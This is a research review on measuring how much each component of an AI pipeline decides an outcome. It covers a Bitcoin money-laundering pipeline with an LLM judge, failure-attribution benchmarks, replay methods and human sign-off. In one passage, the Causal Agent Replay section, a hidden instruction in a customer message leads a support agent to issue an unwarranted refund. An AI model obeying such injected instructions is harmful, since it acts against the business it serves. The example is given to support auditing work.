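One graph model gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets (Bitcoin addresses) linked to it. An investigating agent receives these scores and gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours. A compliance agent then searches six regulatory documents for relevant clauses. The judge, which is Llama 3.1 8B in the standard version, receives the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and decides whether to flag the transaction.

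Two components can change that verdict. A gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses do not support it. An override then flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, regardless of the judge's verdict or the gate's result. The pipeline escalates a case to a suspicious activity report, which a financial firm files with the authorities, only if the transaction also scores at least 0.70.

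The transactions come from Elliptic++, a public dataset introduced in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023). It contains 203,769 transactions, of which 2% are labeled "illicit" and 21% "licit", meaning lawful. The status of the rest is unknown.

Chaughule and colleagues used 120 cases. Eighty were lawful controls, half with high transaction scores and half with low ones. The other 40 were linked to wallets labeled illicit, but only 8 of these transactions were illicit themselves, and the other 32 were lawful. A wallet gets the illicit label if it took part in even one illicit transaction, so its other transactions may be lawful.

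Under the null policies, a switched-off judge abstains, a switched-off gate lets everything through and a switched-off override never fires. The researchers also ran 13 negative controls, which are checks that would expose a fault in the method. For example, a variable that no component reads must receive no responsibility. Three of the 13 controls hold by construction, so they test only the software. The researchers also tested their calculations on problems with known answers. In an 11–0 vote, each voter should have a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result.

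### Which component produced the flags

The pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587, which amounts to about 70 of the 120 cases. Shapley credit divides that probability as follows:

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 | 0.587 |
| 80 lawful controls | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 | 0.493 |
| 40 wallet-linked cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |

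The override's credit is about 94% of the total. The 95% confidence interval for the override's credit is 0.47 to 0.64, and the interval for the judge's is 0.09 to 0.15, so chance variation between cases is very unlikely to explain the ranking.

All of the judge's +0.119 credit comes from the lawful controls, where every flag is a false alarm. The gate's credit is negative because it cancelled most of those flags. The judge contributed only mistakes, but a reader who saw only the figures for all 120 cases could take its credit for a modest but useful contribution.

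The override was also inaccurate. It flagged 31 of the 40 wallet-linked cases, but these included only 4 of the 8 illicit transactions. The judge flagged none of the 8, so about 4 of the pipeline's roughly 70 flags were on illicit transactions. Picking 70 of the 120 cases at random would have found between 4 and 5 on average. Credit measures how much a component contributed to the flags, whether or not the flags were correct.

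The per-case measure of causation identified the same component, the override. Of 160 stored traces, 70 ended in a flag. The override was a but-for cause of all 70 flags, and the judge of at most 6. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because the traces come from the pipeline's first runs, when a technical fault had disabled much of the judge's work.

### A prompt that was cut short

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, called its context length. Chaughule and colleagues did not set this limit in their first runs, so the server software, Ollama, applied its default and cut off longer prompts without warning. According to Ollama's documentation page *Context length*, the default depends on the computer's graphics memory: about 4,000 tokens below 24 gibibytes, 32,000 from 24 to 48, and 256,000 above that. The same pipeline's judge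 could therefore work on one computer and fail on another.

The researchers reran the 120 cases with both of the lower limits. The judge returned a verdict every time with 32,000 tokens, but returned none in 70% of cases with 4,000. The credits changed too:

| Context length | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 4,000 tokens | +0.497 | −0.012 | +0.095 |

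With the shorter limit, the judge's credit is indistinguishable from zero. The gate's credit becomes positive, as if it were causing flags, although it is designed to cancel them. Only the finding about the override still holds despite the fault.

An auditor who had only the first runs would have concluded that the judge had no effect. That would have been a fair description of the system as it ran, but the cause was a missing setting, not the judge's place in the design. Auditors should therefore check that every component returned a valid output before they calculate any credit. The researchers had a similar problem with a second dataset, where the entire first run produced no verdicts because a network proxy intercepted the calls to the model.

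### Where credit and causation disagree

To compare the measures on a harder problem, Chaughule and colleagues changed the override so that it could also clear a transaction. The new rule cancels a flag that has passed the gate if every linked wallet scores below 0.50. They used stored outputs from two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, to work out what the rule would have done, but did not deploy it.

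The new power made almost no difference to outcomes. It lowered the probability of a flag in one case with Llama, from 0.20 to 0, and in none with Qwen. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already cancelled every flag, but the new power still received a credit of −1/6. Its responsibility under per-case causation was zero in all eight.

The −1/6 comes from averaging over the six orders in which an analyst could switch on the three components:

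| Order of switching on | Effect of adding the override |
|---|---|
| Judge, override, gate | Cancels the judge's flag (−1) |
| Judge, gate, override | None, because the gate has cancelled the flag |
| Gate, judge, override | None, because the gate has cancelled the flag |
| Any of the three orders with the override before the judge | None, because there is no flag yet |

The override cancels a flag in one order out of six, so its average credit is −1/6. The gate's credit is also −1/6 and the judge's is +1/3, so the credits sum to zero.

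Per-case causation depends only on what happened in the recorded run. In that run, the gate cancelled the flag first, so the override had nothing to cancel. The formal definition comes from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005), which discusses a similar problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, but the bottle was already broken, so his throw is not a cause. The altered override is not a cause for the same reason, because the gate had already cancelled the flag.

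The gate's responsibility also changes, from 1 to 1/2. With the original override, switching off the gate would have let the flag through. The altered override would have cancelled the flag, so the analyst has to switch off the override before the gate makes a difference.

Each answer is correct for its own question. An investigator who wants to know why the pipeline cleared a particular transaction should use per-case causation, because the override did nothing to that transaction. An engineer considering removing the gate needs to know that the override would cancel the same flags, and the credit of −1/6 reflects this.

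Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, reject the verdict on Billy and hold both throwers equally responsible. They compare them to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment without knowing about each other. We would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first. By the same reasoning, the gate and the override in the pipeline would be equally responsible, which matches their equal credits.

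The objection is partly valid for pipelines, because an engineer may have put the gate before the override for no particular reason. Swapping them would make the gate the component with zero responsibility, without changing any decision. But an investigator reconstructing an incident still has to follow the actual order, because it is part of what happened.

A mathematical proof does not settle which measure to use either. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies responsibility for database query results, argues that there is no single valid measure and that Shapley's properties are not enough to establish one.

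The −1/6 also depends on the null policies. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses Shapley values, but it assumes that absent agents do whatever they can to prevent the outcome. In its example, two cars crash on a snowy road because neither brakes. Braking would have given one car an 80% chance of stopping and the other a 40% chance, so the first gets a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the cars would still have had a 12% chance of crashing if both had braked.

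If we apply this assumption to the eight disputed combinations, an absent gate rejects every flag instead of letting it through. No combination of components then produces a flag, so every credit is zero. That includes the override's credit, which removes the disagreement with per-case causation. However, this approach can never give a component negative credit, so it would hide that the gate cancels the judge's false alarms. It is better suited to drivers who should have prevented a crash than to a gate with a fixed job.

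### Whether the judge follows the evidence or the score

The researchers next tested whether the judge based its verdicts on the evidence. They showed the judge each of 76 case files twice, once with a transaction score of 0.10 and once with 0.90, and kept everything else identical. The score effect is the share of files flagged at 0.90 minus the share flagged at 0.10, so an effect of 100 points means that the score alone determined the verdict.

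The files consisted of 28 invented cases based on known money-laundering patterns, 24 real Bitcoin transactions, and 24 files that tested a made-up policy with known answers. The 28 invented cases were in matched pairs that differed only in the decisive facts. The researchers used two prompts. The pipeline's own prompt instructs the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score, while a neutral prompt describes the score as an uncertain estimate.

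| Score effect, in percentage points | Laundering patterns, pipeline prompt | Laundering patterns, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the deployed judge) | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The deployed judge followed the score in nearly every case. Its prompt told it to, but that explains only part of the effect, since the neutral prompt removed only about half of it. The larger Llama model relied on the score much less when the evidence described recognisable events. On the Bitcoin transactions, every model followed the score completely with the pipeline's prompt. Qwen2.5 14B has a zero in the last column because it never flagged anything, so the zero does not show that it judged the evidence well.

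The Bitcoin evidence is hard for any judge to use. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, explain that Elliptic disguised the feature values in its original dataset and did not publish their meanings, to protect its intellectual property. A judge given these numbers cannot tell a large payment from a high fee. Chaughule and colleagues accept that it may then be reasonable to rely on the detector's score, because the detector is fairly good.

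The deployed judge's behaviour is harder to excuse when the evidence is clear. When the researchers gave a violating case a low score or a compliant case a high one, the judge followed the misleading score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The judge's citations were also a poor guide to its reasoning. The researchers hid the score and replaced the relevant clauses with ones about a different kind of laundering. The deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% when it had the right clauses. Those verdicts may be correct, but in 50 of its 123 flags the judge quoted an irrelevant clause word for word as the basis. Llama 3.1 70B did this more often, in 103 of 138 flags. Every such quotation passed the pipeline's citation check, which tests only whether the quoted text exists.

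An analyst reading one of these justifications would see an accurate quotation from a real regulation, but the quotation might be irrelevant to the case. The override might also have flagged the transaction anyway, so the component that wrote the justification may not be the one that made the decision.

### Why changing the score hardly changes the flag

The score controls the judge but has little effect on the final flag. The researchers tested this on all 120 cases with the path method. As the score rose, Llama went from flagging nothing at 0.1 and 0.3 to flagging 15% of samples at 0.5 and everything at 0.7 and above, but the probability of a final flag rose by only 0.037. The gate let through just 32 of Llama's 600 flags, and the override decided nearly all the rest. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the gate let none through and the final flag did not change.

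The transaction score hardly affects flags, but it does affect suspicious activity reports. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 had a direct effect of 0.32 on the probability of a report with Llama and 0.55 with Qwen, because a rule requires a score of at least 0.70 for a report. Measuring only the score's effect on flags would therefore understate its effect on the pipeline's decisions.

### Hiding the score from the judge

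As a remedy, Chaughule and colleagues tried a "blind-first" version that removes all scores from the judge's prompt and runs the wallet rule separately. If the judge and the rule disagree, or the gate does not support the judge's flag, the case goes to a person.

Without the score, Llama flagged every case. Qwen2.5 14B did somewhat better. With Qwen as the judge, this version sent all 8 illicit transactions to a person, but it also sent 73% of the lawful controls, up from 57% in the original version.

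Qwen also flagged 72% of the lawful transactions with high scores but only 37% of those with low scores, although it could not see the scores. As the previous section described, the evidence still carried traces of the score. The clause search had the same problem. On the invented laundering cases, it found only 14% of the relevant clauses, compared with 52% when the researchers built the search from the facts of the case.

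Some figures for both versions follow from the design alone:

| Result | Why it could not have been otherwise |
|---|---|
| The override gets all the credit for flags in cases that the judge never flags | A component that never acts adds nothing to any combination |
| The transaction score has no direct effect on the flag | Only the judge's prompt carries the score to the flag |
| In the blind-first version, the judge and the wallet rule get equal credit for escalation | Escalation requires both |
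| In the blind-first version, the gate gets no credit for sending a case to a person | A flag goes to a person whether or not the gate supports it |

Experiments were still needed to measure the three rates that determine the 94%, which are how often the judge flags a case, how often the gate rejects the flag and how often a wallet scores above 0.90.

### A test on new transactions

The wallet model's training data overlapped with some of the lawful controls, so the researchers built a separate test from 26 illicit and 48 lawful transactions. The transaction detector had cleared all of them, and none had a close connection to the wallets active in the training period.

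The pipeline flagged 12 of the 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of the 48 lawful ones (38%). An illicit transaction was 1.23 times as likely to be flagged as a lawful one (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.14), so the data are consistent with no difference. Every flag came from the override. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the pipeline might do better on ordinary ones, but the test shows that a component can decide every flag and still be bad at telling illicit transactions from lawful ones.

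Weak wallet scores are part of the reason. The wallet model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.28 out of 1. This seems to be typical for the dataset. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) found that a standard model's F1 on illicit wallets fell from 0.846 to 0.291 when they trained it only on earlier wallets and tested it on later ones. Better use of the available data would help, however. When Chaughule and colleagues combined ten features of the transaction graph in a simple statistical model, illicit transactions in a larger sample were 3.19 times as likely as lawful ones to be flagged, compared with 1.80 times for the override's rule.

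The researchers also tried a version of the pipeline on AMLworld, a set of simulated bank transfers. It flagged 7 of 20 laundering cases and 1 of 40 lawful transfers with low scores. The judge by itself flagged 1 of the 20 laundering cases. As before, most detections came from the override, which flagged 6 of the 7 based on the scores of related transfers. Those scores were so close to the override's threshold that a small change could have altered the result.

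### Two systems in which the language model writes and another part decides

Chaughule and colleagues carried out smaller audits of two published systems. One, *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025), detects long-running cyberattacks. A graph model looks for unusual groups of events in a computer's logs and discards the less suspicious ones. A language model then writes an attack report about the rest. The system's detection F1 of 0.96 measures only the graph model's performance, because the language model runs after detection.

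The audit tested whether the language model could have corrected the graph model's mistakes. The researchers gave the language model 26 groups of events, 8 malicious and 18 benign, including benign groups that the graph model would have discarded. It described all 26 as attacks, and still called them all malicious when the researchers removed the wording about an alert and asked for an explicit verdict. A security analyst should therefore not treat a convincing report from this system as a second opinion on the alert.

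*RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help label cryptocurrency accounts involved in money laundering. The model grades suspicion as high, medium, low or none, and its grades matched those of human experts for 95 of 113 accounts (84.1%). But Chaughule and colleagues found that the published code assigns the label 1 to every account graded high, medium or low, and drops accounts graded "none" without labeling them. The label 0 comes only from a fixed rule that skips certain accounts.

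The researchers then ran the model twice on identical information about 40 accounts, and 21 of the grades changed. Adding false warnings also changed 21 grades, so the warnings had no visible effect beyond the model's usual variation between runs. The final label changed for at most 1 account in each group of 20.

Chaughule and colleagues conclude that the mapping rule, not the language model, determines the label. This is true of the choice between a high and a low grade, which doesn't affect the label. But the model can still keep an account out of the dataset by answering "none". In the procedure Lin and colleagues describe, the system also uses high grades to choose whose trading partners to examine next. The model could therefore have considerable influence on which accounts enter the dataset, even if it has little on their labels.

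Both audits used a small Llama model instead of the models the systems' developers had chosen. This could have affected the OCR-APT result, since a stronger model might have recognised the benign events. The choice of model matters less for RiskTagger's labels, because the code treats the three grades alike whichever model assigns them.

### What a replication would settle

The main audit covers one pipeline in depth, with only 8 illicit transactions in the original set and 26 in the new one. In the original version, the judge alone flagged none of the illicit transactions in either set, but there were too few cases to show that it never would. Chaughule and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on the whole Elliptic++ test period and reporting results separately for illicit and lawful transactions.

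More cases from the same dataset would not solve every problem. Šafář and colleagues point out that nobody outside Elliptic can verify its labels, because the company did not publish the links to real-world organisations on which they depend. They also found that many features describe the Bitcoin addresses as they stood after the test period ended. A detector that uses these features may look better in tests than it would in real use. A second dataset with labels that others can check would show more reliably which components find illicit transactions.

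It is also unclear how far the findings about the judge apply to other judges. All four models date from 2024, and the research team wrote and reviewed the compliance cases without compliance officers. A useful experiment would give a current model the real amounts, dates and counterparties, and then show it a false score. If the model still followed the score, the problem would lie with language-model judges more generally, but if it followed the evidence, the original findings would more likely be due to unreadable data and older models.

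The credits are also calculated with the investigating agent's evidence held fixed. That agent saw the scores, and in 17 of 154 investigations one of its tools returned information derived from the labels. Rerunning the investigation without the scores or the label-derived information would show how much influence the current figures leave out. The per-case analysis would also be worth repeating on traces from the full prompt, with every gate result recorded, because the existing traces come from the faulty runs.

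The disagreement over the −1/6 needs no replication, since anyone can check the arithmetic, but no one knows how often it would arise in pipelines that organisations use. The altered override was hypothetical, and it produced the clearest disagreement in only eight combinations of case and model. Pipelines with several safeguards that cancel the same outputs would be the best place to look for more disagreements.

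## Can influence be read from the record, or must the pipeline be re-run?

To audit the Bitcoin pipeline, Chaughule and colleagues ran its judge many times under changed conditions. Many auditors cannot do this, because the vendor refuses access or has retired the model since the decision, or because running the pipeline would send real letters or payments. Reading logs takes few resources, works on past cases and needs no access to the live system. The dispute is over how much auditors can establish from logs.

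A complete log for the fictitious lender contains the outputs of the rule and the judge. Because fixed logic combines these outputs, an analyst can calculate from the log alone that switching off the judge would free 70 applicants and switching off the rule would free 20.

In the log, the judge objected to 80 of the 100 applicants whom the rule flagged (80%) and to 70 of the other 900 (8%). The log alone is not enough to determine how much the fraud score affected the judge, who may have followed the score or may have objected because applicants with high scores had worse files. When the lender repeated the run with the score hidden, the two rates fell to 10% and 6%, which suggests that the judge had mostly followed the score.

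A log is enough to measure a component's influence when fixed logic combines the recorded outputs. If changing the component's output would change a language model's input, that model has to be re-run, because no formula gives its response.

### Finding the error in a failure log

Most of the evidence comes from failure attribution, the task of finding which agent and which step caused a system to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. They define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

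(i\*, t\*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Here τ is the recorded run, τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run after someone corrects agent *i*'s action at step *t*, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

This definition describes a re-run, but the annotators did not perform one. Three experts read the logs and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. They spent 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. A high score on Who&When therefore shows agreement with these experts, who may be wrong about the cause.

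Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the decisive step, but was correct in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

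The methods were more useful when their results were aggregated across failures. For one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but an applicant could not use it to learn what went wrong in her case.

Log readers have since improved considerably. The best result on the benchmark as of August 2026 comes from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The table shows how often each method found the decisive step without knowing the right answer to the original question:

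| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Opus 5 reads the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5 builds and explores a graph of the log | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the stronger model. On the automatically generated systems, replacing GPT-4o with Anthropic's Opus 5 added 33 percentage points, and the graph added another 9. The graph shows what each agent took from earlier agents, and the model follows these links backwards, checking them against the log. Opus 5 reached only 50.4% when it received the finished graph as a single block of text.

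Weaker models benefited more from a well-organised log. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent alone raised the older Sonnet 4's score from 20.6% to 48.4%. An organisation can therefore make its logs easier to diagnose by recording this structure when the pipeline runs.

Even the best method chose the wrong step in 45% of the shorter logs and 71% of the longer ones. On the hand-built system, it only equalled two earlier methods.

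A high score can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that on three sets of customer-service failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. The agents had usually given up, and by convention the label marks the point where they did. The researchers replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that made success impossible. This problem is much smaller on Who&When. Always naming the first step scores only about 16% on the automatically generated systems, so the 55.2% reflects real skill.

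### Simulating a correction without running it

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) falls between reading the record and re-running the pipeline. It uses a language model to predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, without running the agents again.

The model first lists suspicious steps in the log. It then draws a dependency graph, linking step *p* to a later step *q* if it judges that *p* was both necessary and sufficient for *q*. It uses this graph to choose a first suspect.

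DCFA next writes a corrected version of the log. To test step *i*, it joins the corrected steps up to *i* to the original steps after *i*, and predicts the final answer. The gain from correcting step *i* is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i−1),

where S(i) is the similarity between the predicted answer and the right one. DCFA moves from the suspect to neighbouring steps in the graph as long as it finds positive gains, and then chooses the decisive error from the steps it has collected.

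In one log, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9. At step 12, another agent made up a solution. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because it predicted that correcting either earlier step would not fully repair the answer.

DCFA found up to 53.2% of the decisive steps in the automatically generated systems and 24.1% in the hand-built one. These scores are slightly below those of Bakish and colleagues, although DCFA had the advantage of being given the right answer. A lender could rarely supply that answer, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

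The simulated corrections also helped little, raising average accuracy across both sets of logs from 30.1% to 32.7%, while the time per log rose from 32 to 300 seconds. One likely reason is that the steps after *i* come from the original run, in which the agents were responding to the uncorrected error. In a real re-run, they might have responded differently.

### Scoring sources by similarity

A simpler way to use a log is to measure how closely each source resembles the final answer. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, do this for agents that consult several tools. Their score for a source *d* is

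S(d) = 0.40 × FA + 0.30 × AVG + 0.20 × PERSIST + 0.10 × DEPTH.

FA is the similarity in meaning between the source and the final answer. AVG is the source's average similarity to the model's reasoning steps, and PERSIST is the share of those steps whose similarity exceeds 0.30. DEPTH is 1/(1 + n), where *n* is the number of reasoning steps linked to the source. If there are none, the method uses only FA and DEPTH, weighted 0.80 and 0.20. The researchers chose the default weights by intuition and state that the scores do not measure causes.

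To check the ranking, they removed the highest-ranked source, ran the agent again and compared the new answer with the old one. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked source:

| Scenario | Similarity to the original answer without the top source | Similarity without the bottom source |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment advice | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel planning | 0.75 | 0.89 |

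Removing the top source changed the answer more than removing the bottom source in all three scenarios. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking would pass all three comparisons one time in eight. The check used one model and invented data, and it did not test the order of the sources in between. The paper doesn't report how much the answers vary with no sources removed.

The career example is more convincing because the decision itself changed. Without a fictional student's social media profile, the agent recommended that the student become a data scientist instead of a policy analyst. In a separate trial, 46 of 50 participants found the ranked sources helpful, but their approval does not show that the ranking was right.

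Similarity is a better measure of influence when the outcome is a written recommendation than when it is a refusal. A fraud score of 0.93 could decide a loan application yet have almost nothing in common with the wording of the letter. A similarity score would also carry over the error if the justification misstated which component decided, which could happen in the Bitcoin pipeline.

### Re-running from a chosen step

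*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call carries out the harm, but the agent made the mistake in the previous step, when it decided to refund the order.

Causal Agent Replay finds that decision by resampling. It keeps the steps before step *k* as recorded, lets the same model choose step *k* again, and continues to the end. It repeats this several times and measures how far the probability of the bad outcome falls.

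Resampling the first step also resamples every later step, so a harmless lookup can seem to matter because the agent makes a better decision afterwards. Since the size of the fall is therefore not enough to locate the cause, Shah blames the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically detectable effect. In the refund example, this is the decision, because issuing the refund follows from it. The result depends partly on the number of runs, since a small effect at a later step may be undetectable in only a few runs.

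When a failure needs two mistakes, the method divides the blame by Shapley value. Shah tested this on a simulated system with a known answer, in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The known total effect of 0.91 corresponds to each step having a 30% chance of going wrong when resampled. The probability of a bad outcome is then 0.09 with both steps resampled, 0.30 with one resampled and 1 with neither. The credit for each step should be

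½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. In another simulation, it correctly found the one decisive step. These tests show that the calculations work, but Shah did not test their accuracy on real agents.

Resampling shows no effect for a judge that objects every time, as does sampling alternative messages. For such a judge, the analyst would need to force a particular action, which Causal Agent Replay can do.

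Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for a replacement that repairs the failure. A language model suggests three small corrections to a step, and CausalFlow works through the later steps with each one. The step's causal responsibility score is

CRS = 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four sets of tasks. The rate was highest for school mathematics problems (52.4%) and lowest for difficult web-search questions (21.9%). Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that many of the web searches had failed to find the necessary information, which a small correction to one step could not supply.

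Some of these results are predictions, although the method calls this stage "re-execution". In the two sets of web-browsing tasks, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. When the researchers checked 30 repairs from each set by hand, they confirmed 91% and 86%. The model that suggested the corrections could also see the right answer, and withholding it lowered the result on the web-search questions by 21 percentage points. The 42.7% therefore overstates what CausalFlow could do for a pipeline whose right answers are unknown.

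Re-running every step can also take a lot of compute. A 66-step run would need 198 continuations if an analyst tried three corrections per step, or 330 if they resampled each step five times.

### When a re-run does not repeat

A re-run can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Shah notes that the outputs of hosted language models can vary even at their least random setting, because the provider's computers process requests in changing batches. Random events elsewhere in the pipeline also cause differences between runs.

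Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that blaming an agent's behaviour on its earlier history requires evidence from real re-runs. They also show how such re-runs can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a system whose simulated tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

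The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made every copy match the original. An analyst who had compared the copies only with each other would have wrongly concluded that the replay was accurate. But the final result was the same in every case, so the differences would not have mattered to someone who needed only the outcome.

Liu and Lu (2026) found a similar pattern in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, where they replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the record in printed text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were only in the printed text. When the researchers ignored it, 66 replays matched with the original settings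 and 70 with the resets.

An auditor replaying fixed code may be able to ignore such changes in wording, but a language model might read the new text and act differently. The checks also miss some differences. In one case, two replays passed every check, but when the researchers ran the same short program at the end of each, it added a playlist record in only one. In the other, the app rejected the program's access token.

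The lender should therefore first re-run its 1,000 applications without changing anything. If 15 decisions differ from the record, an intervention that changes 20 is weak evidence of influence.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build a similar control into their benchmark. A model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the system to the moment before that step, check that it matches the record, and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

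causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by luck. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% succeeded, even though they had selected runs that rarely recovered when restarted near the beginning. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 62% of the time. CausalFlow has no placebo, so where its later steps are random, a step may score 1 by luck.

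### Influence on correct decisions

Failure attribution identifies what caused an error, but components also influence correct decisions. Suppose the lender's judge correctly refuses a fraudulent application that the rule had missed. The judge determined the outcome, but failure attribution would not show this because the outcome was correct.

Studying only failures can also distort estimates of a component's overall importance. If the judge decided 100 cases and got 98 right, a failure log would include only two of them. Conversely, a component's mistake in a refused application may not have influenced the refusal, because another component may also have objected.

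Methods that re-run the pipeline are easier to adapt than methods that read its logs. Causal Agent Replay lets the user define the outcome, so the lender could measure the probability of "refused" whether or not the refusal was correct. CausalFlow could similarly look for a replacement that turns a refusal into an approval. Log-reading methods would need new instructions and new benchmarks, because Who&When defines a decisive error only for failed runs. Even then, naming one step would not show how several components shared the influence.

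### A test with known answers

Settling the dispute requires an experiment that tests both approaches on the same pipelines, where researchers have set each component's influence in advance. For example, they could build a judge that copies the fraud score in a known share of cases and decides the rest from the file. One group would receive only the traces, while the other could re-run the pipeline. Both would estimate each component's effect on correct and incorrect decisions, and the researchers would compare the groups' errors and the resources used.

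Existing work covers parts of this experiment. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, has 12,326 labels from runs in which researchers planted a single error, so they knew the correct labels. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), log readers already make few mistakes on the benchmark's single-agent runs. This is good evidence for reading logs, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the benchmark covers only failures.

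ReplayRCA uses natural failures and tests each log reader by re-running the failed run with its suggestion. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest achieved 32.3. The differences between individual models were too uncertain to rank them. Repairing a run also does not prove that the model found the original cause, because a later action can sometimes compensate for an earlier mistake.

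The benchmark also shows that agreement between log readers is a poor substitute for a re-run. GPT-6 Astra ranked first when Canale and Soulis scored each model by how often it chose the step most popular with the other models, but eighth when they measured repairs. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. Still, the average repair was 48.1 points for replacements at the most popular step, compared with 30.5 at other steps. An auditor with limited access to a pipeline could therefore use several log readers to choose which steps to re-run first.

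## How much does the AI decide when a person signs off?

Researchers usually compare groups of similar cases to measure how much an AI's advice sways the people who can overrule it. An analyst can test a model by running it twice on the same application with one input changed. This is harder with people, because a loan officer who sees a file twice may remember her first decision.

Suppose the fictitious lender hires a loan officer who sees the system's recommendation on every application, can overrule it, and signs the final decision. Some would say the AI is now only an adviser, because she must sign every refusal. Others would say the AI still decides most cases, because a busy officer will usually accept the recommendation.

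Research gives reasons both to doubt and to value human sign-off. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that requiring a human in the loop can be futile, because a person may have full authority and still contribute very little to the outcome. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers who overruled many mistaken risk scores, and recommend leaving people free to do so. Psychologists have documented both automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which means ignoring advice after seeing the machine make mistakes.

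### Why agreement is not influence

How often a loan officer agrees with the system does not by itself show how much the system influences her decisions. Suppose she agrees in 90% of cases. She may read each file carefully, never look at the recommendation, and usually reach the same conclusion because she and the system both rely on the record of missed payments. Or she may read only the recommendation and follow it except in one case out of ten, when she overrides it on a hunch.

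The lender's records would look the same for both officers, but the AI has no influence on the careful officer and a great deal on the other. If the lender secretly reversed every recommendation, the careful officer's decisions would not change. The other officer would approve 10% of the applications the system had originally recommended for approval, instead of 90%.

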